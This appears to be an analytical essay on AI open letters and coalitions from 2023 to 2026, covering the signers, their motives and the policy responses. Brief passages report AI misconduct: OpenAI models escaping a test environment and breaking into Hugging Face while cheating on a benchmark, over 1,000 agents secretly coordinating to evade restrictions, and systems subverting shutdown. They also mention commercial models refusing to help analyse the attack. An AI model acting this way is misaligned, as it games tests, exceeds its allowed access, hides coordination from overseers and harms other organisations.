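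Lazar and his colleagues also argued that the signers were worried about the wrong culprit, because any harm a rogue AI might do was far more likely to come from a "rogue human" using AI, and would come much sooner. That is plausible for fraud or an engineered disease, but less so for extinction, because hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, including themselves, while an AI that escapes control could do so without any person wanting it. Pour pointed out that the signers were also worried about malicious people, and the statement's wording does cover them.

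The essay is more persuasive about power. Lazar and his colleagues argued that the people who control a technology have historically been more dangerous than the technology itself, because they use it to gather wealth and power. They warned that company heads who wanted to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters" were proposing regulations that would entrench their own position. They also thought AI was already likely to worsen inequality, and that it would undermine freedom in the hands of "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations".

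They connected this to extinction by arguing that a society that cannot restrain companies selling today's systems has little reason to expect it will restrain the same companies when they have something much stronger. So they wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones, and they endorsed the precautionary principle. They also asked whether there was "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement later raised the same issue by making strong public support a condition for lifting its proposed prohibition on superintelligence.

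Pour thought that extinction still had to come first because it is final, while people can recover from inequality and concentrated power. He is probably right about inequality, but it is less clear that people could recover from a dictatorship whose soldiers and police were machines that never changed sides. A disaster's priority also depends on its probability. Lazar and his colleagues thought extinction was too unlikely or too remote to come first, and Pour thought it was likely enough, but none of them gave a number.

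### The British Computer Society's letter

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement was launched, BCS began collecting signatures for a letter taking the opposite view. BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, is the professional body for IT workers in Britain and has around 70,000 members. The British government announced its AI safety summit the same day. BCS published the letter on 18 July. BCS's *The future of AI* gives a total of 1,374 signatures by 14 July.

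The letter begins, "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". It says AI will do a great deal of good if people make the right choices about developing and using it. The signatories asked for professional standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and well-funded regulation, and hoped "Coded in Britain" would become a byword for ethical AI. According to BCS, its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI. As a professional body, BCS has an obvious interest in professional licences, much as Altman's critics thought OpenAI had an interest in licensing AI companies.

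This directly contradicted the extinction statement, and signing it required more certainty. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% would struggle to sign a text saying there is no existential threat.

Fortune (2023) reported that the signers wanted to "counter 'A.I. doom'". Parmar went further and said the letter showed that "the tech community" did not believe in a nightmare of "evil robot overlords". The signatures can't show that, because even if every signer had belonged to BCS, they would have been only about 2% of its members. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* called them experts, but BCS published only 55 of the names. They included respected academics such as Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, who study the ethics of technology at Oxford, and Alan Bundy, an AI professor in Edinburgh. Others came from a bank, the health service and the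 Department for Work and Pensions. At least 24 of the 55 listed a BCS fellowship, membership or office beside their name.

None of those 55 names appears on the available copies of the extinction list, but 96% of the BCS signers' names are unpublished, so some people may have signed both.

### Mozilla's statement on openness

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, disputed who should be allowed to have AI, but didn't deny that it could be very dangerous.

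Mozilla and Columbia University gathered signatures for the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla released in October 2023, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park. The statement gives the total number of signers as 1,821. They agreed that openness, transparency and broad access should be "a global priority", the phrase the Center for AI Safety had used in its statement on extinction.

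They conceded that people can abuse openly available models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight control by companies could protect society. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power, and closed by calling openness "an antidote, not a poison".

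Mozilla listed 82 names at the top of its letter, many of them unlikely allies. Ng and Narayanan signed, as did LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, and Anjney Midha of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The open-source developers included Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models, and Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation. The critics of corporate power included Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League; and Abeba Birhane, who later studied regulatory capture by AI companies.

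Mensch and Midha had money at stake in lightly regulated AI, while Kak's institute, AI Now, wanted developers to be liable for the harm their systems caused. The letter called for "lowering the barriers to entry", which suited Mistral, and for tools to help regulators "monitor large scale AI systems", which suited AI Now. The signers said they held different views on how to manage and release open-source AI, but they all opposed a future in which a few companies kept the strongest models secret with the help of governments.

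Signatures on the Mozilla letter, like those on the extinction statement, don't show that the signers shared one opinion. LeCun signed it believing that extinction from AI was a fantasy. Others may have signed because they thought AI so dangerous that outsiders needed to inspect it.

### The people who signed both

At least two of the 82 named signers of Mozilla's letter had also signed the extinction statement. They were Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and Bruce Schneier.

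The texts are compatible because one is about how much a danger matters and the other is about how to reduce danger. They conflict only if open models make extinction more likely, which neither text addresses. Tang could consistently believe that AI might end humanity and that the best protection is to let many people study it.

Schneier is a weaker example, because he did not think AI would cause human extinction. Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, wrote that he "should also learn not to sign on to group statements". Five months later he signed Mozilla's statement. He did think catastrophic risk from AI and robots deserved attention, especially because they act on the physical world. But he expected weaker machines to reveal new security problems long before very dangerous ones existed. Both signatures fit these views, except for the word "extinction" in the first statement.

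EleutherAI's staff signed different letters. Its head of alignment research, Curtis Huebner, and a colleague signed the extinction statement, while Biderman and Aviya Skowron signed Mozilla's letter. People who publish models can also think AI is dangerous.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Supporters of openness kept organising. In December 2023 Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance with around 50 founding members, including Stability AI and Hugging Face, which hosts open models (Fortune, 2023). In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, urged American officials to use "great caution" before regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

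By July 2026 the threat looked more immediate. Chinese open-weight models had become popular, the Trump administration was debating how to respond, and technology companies feared a ban. On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter asking policymakers to support open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X.

Park (2026), in *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show*, counted at least 25 signers and attributed the silence of OpenAI and Anthropic to competitive strategy. OpenAI had signed by Monday, the fourth day, so it cannot be classed as a refuser. Google also joined that weekend. The list reached 235 organisations by 2 August, and a later copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has about 270.

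The table compares the prominent names on Mozilla's list with those on the August copy of the new list. Mozilla listed individuals, so the first column gives their employers, who may not have agreed with them.

| Group | Mozilla statement, October 2023 | Open-weights letter, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that release open models | Meta, Mistral | Meta, Mistral |
| Open-source developers and hosts | EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Linux Foundation, Open Source Initiative | EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Linux Foundation |
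| Critics of corporate power and digital-rights groups | AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Access Now | None of these |
| Companies that sell mostly closed models | None | Google, OpenAI |
| Chip and cloud companies | None | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon, Microsoft |

Mozilla signed both letters. The second list of signatories adds some of the largest technology companies but lacks the groups most suspicious of such companies. Several nonprofits signed the second letter, so the organisers did not restrict it to businesses, but they may never have approached AI Now.

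Groups critical of the industry could support open models and still have plenty of reasons not to sign the 2026 letter. The 2023 signers had worried about power and accountability. The 2026 signers still complained about concentrated power, but they wrote mostly about American leadership, cheaper AI for business and avoiding "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. The older alliance was still active in November 2025, when Mozilla organised a letter asking European leaders to use open-source AI. Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use open source AI* describes more than 40 signers from industry, the open-source community and civil society.

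Apple and Anthropic were not among the signers in August. We can't infer Apple's views from its absence. Anthropic published its own position on 27 July, which Willison (2026) summarised in *Open letters about AI development*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, feared that authoritarian governments would build stronger models than America's and that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", but said Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He therefore agreed with the signers that open models should not be banned, but disagreed about how dangerous they were likely to become.

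The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement in 2023, but their companies' different choices in 2026 show that signing had committed them to little. Microsoft, Asana and Notion, which each had a founder or senior executive on the extinction list, also backed the new open-weights letter. Backing it was consistent with signing the extinction statement, because the letter acknowledges that open models carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can take back a model after release and modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never see.

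Financial interests explain some of the choices. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Nvidia gains from every new model because each needs chips, while cheap open models could reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which were preparing to go public. By that reasoning, OpenAI should not have signed, but it did. Perhaps it expected open models to survive anyway and did not want to be seen opposing them. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that he signed because he thought a ban would set an awful precedent.

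An accident that month gave both sides evidence. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The models were closed, which supports the signers' claim that closed models are not inherently safe. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so its staff used open models that they could run themselves. But OpenAI could switch off its models afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model could not delete copies that other people had already downloaded, which is Amodei's main objection. The break-in also did not need the "rogue human" whom Lazar and his colleagues had expected to come first.

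## The October 2025 superintelligence statement: an alliance of left, right and religious figures

Organisers of the 2023 texts had mostly approached researchers and people in the technology industry. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute approached a much wider range of people. Soon after the superintelligence statement came out on 22 October, Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the top ten names: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Mike Mullen and Joe Crowley. Only the first three are AI researchers. Bannon and Beck are right-wing broadcasters, Mullen is a retired admiral who was once America's most senior military officer, and Crowley is a former Democratic congressman.

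Max Tegmark said that arguments about AI had "mostly been the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now gone mainstream. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported that Tegmark wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. That aim explains much of the list, because pastors and broadcasters are better placed than computer scientists to make a technology disreputable. O'Brien also saw the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as the organisers' attempt to appeal to President Donald Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement.

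The Future of Life Institute's website now misdates the launch. Hardin's press release is dated 27 March 2026 and the institute's list of open letters gives 22 September 2025, but the Associated Press published O'Brien's story on 22 October 2025.

### Who signed, and who explained why

| Group | Prominent signers | Reasons in the launch release |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | Bengio, Hinton, Russell | Nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe |
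| Nobel laureates in other fields | Daron Acemoglu (economics), Beatrice Fihn (peace), John Mather and Frank Wilczek (physics) | No comment |
| Populist right | Bannon, Beck | No comment |
| Religious leaders | Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim (evangelicals), Paolo Benanti (the pope's AI adviser) | From Moore and Kim: superintelligence is uncontrollable and, for Moore, immoral |
| Democrats and a former head of state | Rice, Crowley, Mary Robinson (Ireland) | From Robinson only: a threat to our common humanity |
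| Military and national security | Mullen, Jon Wolfsthal, Mark Beall | From Wolfsthal and Beall: a lethal technology may escape control |
| Business | Branson, Wozniak | No comment |
| Writers, entertainers and royals | Yuval Noah Harari, Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am, Prince Harry and Meghan | Loss of control, replacement of people, harm to children |

Hardin's release contains comments from eleven signers, but none from Bannon, Beck, Rice, Mullen or Benanti, whose names made the alliance newsworthy. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reports that Bannon and Beck did not immediately reply when Reuters asked for comment. The launch therefore showed that these five had signed, but their reasons have to come from what they said elsewhere.

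Some of the less famous signers matter more than the celebrities. Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* took his signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right. The article discloses that the institute funds Transformer's publisher. Kim runs the National Association of Evangelicals. Both men have large followings that no computer scientist could reach, though neither can speak for every American evangelical.

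It is less clear whether Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, signed. Mowshowitz listed his comment among those of the signers, but Beyer wrote of dangers "raised by these leading thinkers", which sounds like an outsider praising the signers. In its next newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the institute counted seven former members of Congress from both parties and mentioned no sitting member. By then the signers also included eight Nobel laureates, up from five at the launch, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in Beijing.

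### What the signers opposed

Loss of control was the most common worry. Five of the eleven wrote explicitly about control, including Fry, who feared "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, compared the technology to a weapon. He thought nobody should release something as lethal as humanity, but faster and smarter, until its developers knew it could not escape. Only Russell and Beall mentioned extinction.

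Some signers also thought the project was wrong in itself. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Robinson said the pursuit of superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity", and Beall, a former Pentagon official, called it potentially "the ultimate expression of human hubris". Kim was milder, fearing that people would miss AI's "potential to alleviate suffering" if they raced ahead without moral guidance.

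None of the eleven mentioned jobs. Prince Harry came closest when he said AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". But "human economic obsolescence" is the first danger listed in the Future of Life Institute's preamble, ahead of national security and extinction, and it matters a great deal to Bannon. He has warned that a "technocratic elite" is building a future that threatens the jobs of much of Trump's base, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*. He also thinks AI will decide the future of the species. In an interview with Blaze Media, the company Beck founded, he called it "the central issue of our time".

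Gordon-Levitt, an actor whose wife once sat on OpenAI's board, wanted AI that cures diseases and strengthens national security, but not AI that would "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising. He said technology companies really meant this second kind when they talked about superintelligence. The institute, however, meant AI that outperforms humans, so a ban on superintelligence would leave less capable chatbots that can harm children on the market.

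Several groups made similar complaints about the companies. Bengio wanted the public to have "a much stronger say" in decisions about AI. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said nobody building these systems had "been asking humanity if this is OK". Bannon calls technology executives "broligarchs" and thinks dislike of them will "actually unite the populist left and right".

### A shared belief or a shared target

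All the signers wanted to stop the same few companies from building superintelligence, but they disagreed about whether anyone should ever build it. Bengio spoke of what scientists must learn "to safely advance toward superintelligence", as if it were a reasonable goal. Fry called it "a frontier too far", and Moore saw no need for it at all.

The statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific agreement and public support, so people worried about control and people worried about jobs could both sign. If most scientists agreed in 2040 that they could build a superintelligent system and control it, Bengio might be willing to go ahead. Somebody who signed to protect workers probably wouldn't, because an obedient machine can take people's jobs just as easily, but the ban would stay until the public agreed too. It would also stay if the public were enthusiastic about a new product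 while researchers were still frightened of what comes next.

Because both conditions must be met before the ban can end, anyone who cares about only one of them gets a ban that lasts at least as long as they want, and possibly much longer. Bengio could one day find that scientists are satisfied but voters are not, though he and Moore did not have to settle that in October 2025. The arrangement suits Moore slightly less well. If he thinks that creating such a machine is immoral whatever anyone else believes, the second condition takes his opinion into account but does not let him block the machine on his own.

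The organisers also distinguished superintelligence from AI tools. In Hardin's release they asked for "controllable AI tools" for health, energy and education, so that signing would not mean opposing AI in general. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* pointed out that the signers were not against AI. The musician will.i.am, for example, uses it in his own work. Moore, Gordon-Levitt and Harari all contrasted useful tools with superintelligence, which Moore, a preacher, and Harari, a historian, both called "completely unnecessary". They may have chosen the phrase independently, or the organisers may have suggested it.

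The distinction between tools and superintelligence made the statement easier to sign but might not work in regulation. The companies train general models, sell them as tools, and then train stronger ones. Someone would have to decide when a new model stopped being a tool, and the signers did not need to agree on that.

The signatories also didn't have to agree about China, which the statement doesn't mention. Beall (2025) had told a congressional committee in June that America was in two races with China, one a familiar competition for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and the other an unprecedented race to superintelligence. Someone who makes this distinction can try to win the first race and still want to call off the second, which may explain why an admiral signed alongside peace campaigners. Tristan Harris, a technology campaigner who also signed, hoped that the two governments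 would cooperate. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that Xi Jinping had personally asked for his last meeting with Joe Biden to include an agreement on keeping AI out of nuclear command systems.

The signers had more in common than an enemy. Most of those who explained themselves seemed to sincerely believe that nobody could yet build a superintelligence safely. But they did not agree on what would be wrong with one that people *could* control, or on who should control it.

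### The Trump administration's position

Tegmark hoped the government would step in, but its officials did not want to. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI. A week before the statement's launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Neither man was responding to the statement. Sriram Krishnan did respond to it, calling it a "Stop AI" letter. According to Reuters, industry and government usually object that the worries are unwarranted and that acting on them would hurt innovation and growth.

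The signers had asked for a new prohibition in October 2025. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, in an attempt to remove existing rules. Beyer, in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump’s AI Order* (2025), said the order would create "a lawless Wild West environment" for AI companies.

The administration's position shifted a little in June 2026. Trump issued an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government see their models early, and Beyer complained in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump's Latest AI Executive Order* that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation. On 5 June Trump also said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, noted that this was close to the thinking of Bernie Sanders,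 the left-wing senator from Vermont, who proposed a public fund that month, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. But a government that owns part of OpenAI profits when the company grows, and people who agree that the public deserves a share of the money from AI can still disagree completely about whether to stop building it.

Trump's position was awkward for Bannon, who had helped him win the presidency in 2016. Bannon has responded mostly by blaming the executives, describing policies that please them as "a trap for Trump" that would lose him his most devoted supporters. This lets Bannon attack the policy as a loyal adviser, but that would be harder to keep up if Trump turned out to believe in it himself.

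### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026, about 90 people arrived at a Marriott in New Orleans for an AI conference without knowing who else was coming. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reported that they included church leaders, conservative academics and trade unionists, as well as Trump's supporters in the media and people who had persuaded Sanders to run for president. Participants told Nguyen that Tegmark had invited them. He had already tried out the idea at a meeting in Manhattan.

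The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who works there, said companies tended to dominate such events because of their size and money. Excluding them was a big change from 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the institute's Asilomar principles. Aguirre told Nguyen that some of his former colleagues now ran large corporations and were racing each other to human-level AI.

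Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, was surprised by how quickly the guests agreed. They did not want AI to have legal personhood, or companies to profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots. Even the least popular proposal won the approval of 94% of those present, all but about five people. But Tegmark had chosen the guests, so their agreement reflects his selection at least as much as the views of the American left and right.

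The institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March. It has 33 principles, although *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), an AFP report reprinted in Dawn, gives the number as 34. One principle repeats the 2025 demand with a small change. In October the signers wanted scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and in March the coalition wanted consensus that it "can be done" that way. The second test is easier to pass, because scientists might agree that a careful laboratory could build superintelligence safely and still expect the actual laboratories to do it unsafely.

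The other 32 principles mainly cover matters that the 2025 statement did not address, and many clearly reflect the concerns of a particular member of the coalition. Parents' concerns appear in a demand that companies test chatbots before release, as they would a drug, for effects such as increased suicidal thinking. Unions' concerns appear in a demand to share AI's economic benefits broadly and to make decisions about the future of work democratically. A principle defending family, friendship and "faith communities" reflects the concerns of religious groups, while demands for off-switches and a ban on systems that replicate or improve themselves reflect those of AI safety researchers. The coalition also wanted developers held legally liable for defects, and some executives held criminally responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children.

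Such a long text would normally lose signers, but the institute wrote it over several workshops with the groups it wanted to sign. Each group accepted some principles it cared little about in return for support on the ones that mattered to it. The Project Liberty Institute signed "in strong support of its animating vision" but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Such bargains are common in politics, but they become harder to hold together when someone has to turn the principles into law.

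Many of the October signatories also endorsed the Declaration, including at least six of the ten at the top of the 2025 list (Bengio, Russell, Branson, Bannon, Beck and Rice), as well as Moore, Kim, Acemoglu, Fihn and Gordon-Levitt. This time organised labour joined them, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Nguyen corrected an early report that the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, had signed, because the signature came from a separate body, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. Although the federation itself had not signed, its president, Liz Shuler, called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous" at a press conference with Sanders in April, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

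Another new ally was Meredith Whittaker, who runs the Signal Foundation and co-founded the AI Now Institute, which does the kind of AI ethics research that many people had presented as opposed to extinction warnings in 2023. The text she endorsed includes the ban on superintelligence. It also includes a demand that AI companies have no undue influence over the rules that govern them, which AI ethics researchers had wanted for years.

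Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union, helped draft the Declaration and explained the strategy to Nguyen. Her union could have pushed for child safety by itself, but with limited force. She thought lawmakers would be more nervous if several unions, religious organisations and some political opponents all made the same demand. She also said that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

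The religious and conservative members also introduced a new way of describing their opponents. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, quoted him with approval, and the Declaration's preamble warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. In 2023 Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had accused the Future of Life Institute of serving a vision of enhanced posthumans. The institute may have changed its views since then or adopted its new allies' language, or the accusation may not have been entirely fair.

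After March the institute worked with both sides of the coalition, sometimes separately. Within a week of publishing the Declaration it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions. The Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had ordered the partnership. In May the institute joined a letter to Congress organised largely by labour groups. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the institute added its name after the organisers had delivered the letter. It was also spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, but as a charity it could not endorse candidates. Nguyen thought it unclear how the movement would affect elections.

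### Sanders's ban

Sanders did the most to turn the demand for a ban into legislation. In March 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. The bill refers to the 2025 statement, according to a forum post, *Sen Sanders (I-VT) and Rep Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data…*. Its sponsors also quote the heads of AI companies in the text published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Hassabis and Dario Amodei had both said that year that they would support slowing down if others did too.

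On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. The two men unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. Its demands go well beyond those in either text from the institute.

| | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 |
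|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Ban until scientists and the public agree | Ban on almost the same two conditions | Permanent ban |
| Other advanced AI | Not covered | Independent review of autonomous systems that may be hard to control | Pause until a new federal department sets rules, then approval before release |
| Penalties | None | Criminal penalties for some executives | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |
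| Other countries | Not covered | Not covered | International agreements and export controls |
| Main backers | Scientists, conservatives, Democrats, clergy, celebrities | The same groups, plus unions and parents | Progressives in Congress and some AI company employees |

A permanent ban drops the two conditions that had let Bengio and Moore sign the same text. People who think superintelligence is immoral might prefer the bill, while those who hope to reach it safely one day could sign the statement but would have trouble supporting a permanent ban.

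The bill's target is also wider. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator's office added systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". The office also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies. If abilities like those are enough, a strict regulator might apply the ban to models that companies already had. The distinction between tools and superintelligence, which had reassured so many signers in 2025, would then no longer exempt all existing models.

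The alliance behind the 2025 statement had made it respectable to ask for a ban, but the statement probably wasn't the main reason for the bill. That summer's accidents made the request urgent, and Sanders and Casar cited them to justify the bill, especially the discovery that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had been secretly exchanging messages and cooperating to get round the company's restrictions. A few days after the announcement, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Sanders agreed with him.

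### Where the alliance held and where it split

On 15 September Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington organised by the Future of Life Institute. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) described the event's purpose as persuading Congress to act faster. Acemoglu, who had signed both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, also attended. Two parents described the conversations their children had with chatbots before dying by suicide, and the actress Ashley Judd discussed AI's bias against women. In 2023 critics had argued that the institute's warnings drew attention away from bias.

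The alliance had lasted nearly 11 months, and its members still agreed about what was wrong. Bannon said Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk". Sanders complained that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made nearly all the decisions about AI, and Bannon accused the companies of wanting the public to bear the risk while they kept the profits. *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, an article by a conservative in Beck's outlet, had already argued that the real division was now between citizens and "the systems built to control them", not between left and right.

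Sanders and Bannon did not agree about what to do. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, thought the event showed the limits of their convergence. China is the best example. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" all American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before doing anything at home, with "no chips" and no access to American technology. Either man could have signed the 2025 statement without taking a position on China, and Bannon signed it.

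Sanders's and Bannon's plans overlap more than one would expect from their speeches, because the Sanders bill would also use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence. But Sanders would use the controls to support an agreement with China, while Bannon seemed to want them instead of one. A treaty would also need the consent of the Chinese government, which Bannon hoped to cut off.

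The alliance is also likely to disagree about the size of the state. The columnist who was surprised to agree with Sanders believes in limited government and free markets. Sanders and Casar's bill would create a cabinet department that could forbid companies to release products and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Both sponsors are progressives, and the Associated Press treated the bill mainly as a sign of where that wing of the Democratic Party was heading. Bannon praised Sanders's account of the risk, but that does not mean Republicans would vote for a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

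The House speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that lawmakers would "potentially" need to impose guardrails, which went further than Trump was willing to go. But he ruled out a moratorium because, he said, America would "lose the race". The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though Casar told the assembly that serious protections were "closer than ever".

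Bannon wanted Trump to take executive action rather than wait for Congress, saying that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). The day before, Trump had dismissed fears of an existential threat from AI as "a hoax".

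## Who refused the 2025 statement: company leaders, their staff and policy writers

Max Tegmark says he personally invited the heads of all the American frontier companies to sign the superintelligence statement, and that none of them did. Some of the same people had signed the extinction statement in 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), the 2023 signatories at Anthropic included Dario Amodei, the company's president Daniela Amodei, and two other co-founders.

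Unsurprisingly, these leaders would not ask for a ban on something their companies planned to build. But Tegmark thought their refusal also showed a division among people who work on AI safety.

### Tegmark's two camps

Soon after the launch, Tegmark wrote that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so they would rather their own company or country built it first. Camp B thinks nobody should race, because people could not control the result, or because it would lead to tyranny or extinction. Tegmark wrote that both camps had signed the extinction statement, whereas the 2025 text "conveniently separates the two groups".

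Tegmark also thought the camps disagreed about regulation. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, and camp B favours binding standards like those for medicines, which independent experts must approve before a company can sell them. He wanted the public to notice this disagreement because people kept asking him only whether he was for or against AI.

He admitted that a person's employer was an imperfect guide to their camp. Someone at a leading company had told him that he would have signed the statement if he hadn't feared for his career. Signatures are therefore an imperfect guide too, since that person belongs in camp B but didn't sign.

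Several people who replied to Tegmark said he had left them out. One was annoyed that he did not seem to understand their position, which was to try hard for global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination fails, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. This person does not fit camp A because they want the race to end, but they would let a careful company keep racing in the meantime, which camp B opposes.

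An OpenAI employee said dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the chance of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades was tiny, and felt good about making OpenAI's models more capable. They opposed a general pause on AI, partly because they thought companies would accumulate computing power during the pause and then advance suddenly. They would still "happily support a preemptive ban on dangerous ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

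*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, proposed sorting people by the plan they work on. The first is to stop the race to superintelligence by international agreement and build it safely later. The second is to make the outcome as good as possible if the race continues. Someone who thinks a treaty is unlikely can work on the second plan and still publicly support the first, just as a doctor can treat lung cancer and support a tax on cigarettes. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued that the second plan already had far more money, so even people who had more hope for it should help the first. It also warned that asking people to choose a side would push sincere safety researchers at the companies closer to colleagues who mainly wanted the status of building superintelligence first.

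The two plans conflict in one respect, as a commenter pointed out. Someone who has given up on stopping the race has a reason to want the most careful company to win, and helping it win means helping it go faster.

Tegmark had defenders too. One thought the statement was useful because it broke up an alliance between people who wanted to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who did not. On this view, if building superintelligence would kill everyone, it is dangerous to let the second group call itself part of the safety movement. The argument is reasonable if nearly everyone falls clearly on one side or the other, but if many people in the companies would accept a coordinated slowdown, telling them they are on the other side wastes potential allies. In October 2025 nobody knew how many people in the companies would accept one.

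### The company staff who signed

The Future of Life Institute later counted six signatories at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in leadership. It found none at Meta, xAI, or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

The exception was Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, whose chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed. His signature is weak evidence against the claim, often made by American opponents of a ban, that Chinese companies would never accept one. He cannot commit other companies or his government, and a company behind the frontier would give up less under a ban than the leaders, who expect to reach superintelligence first.

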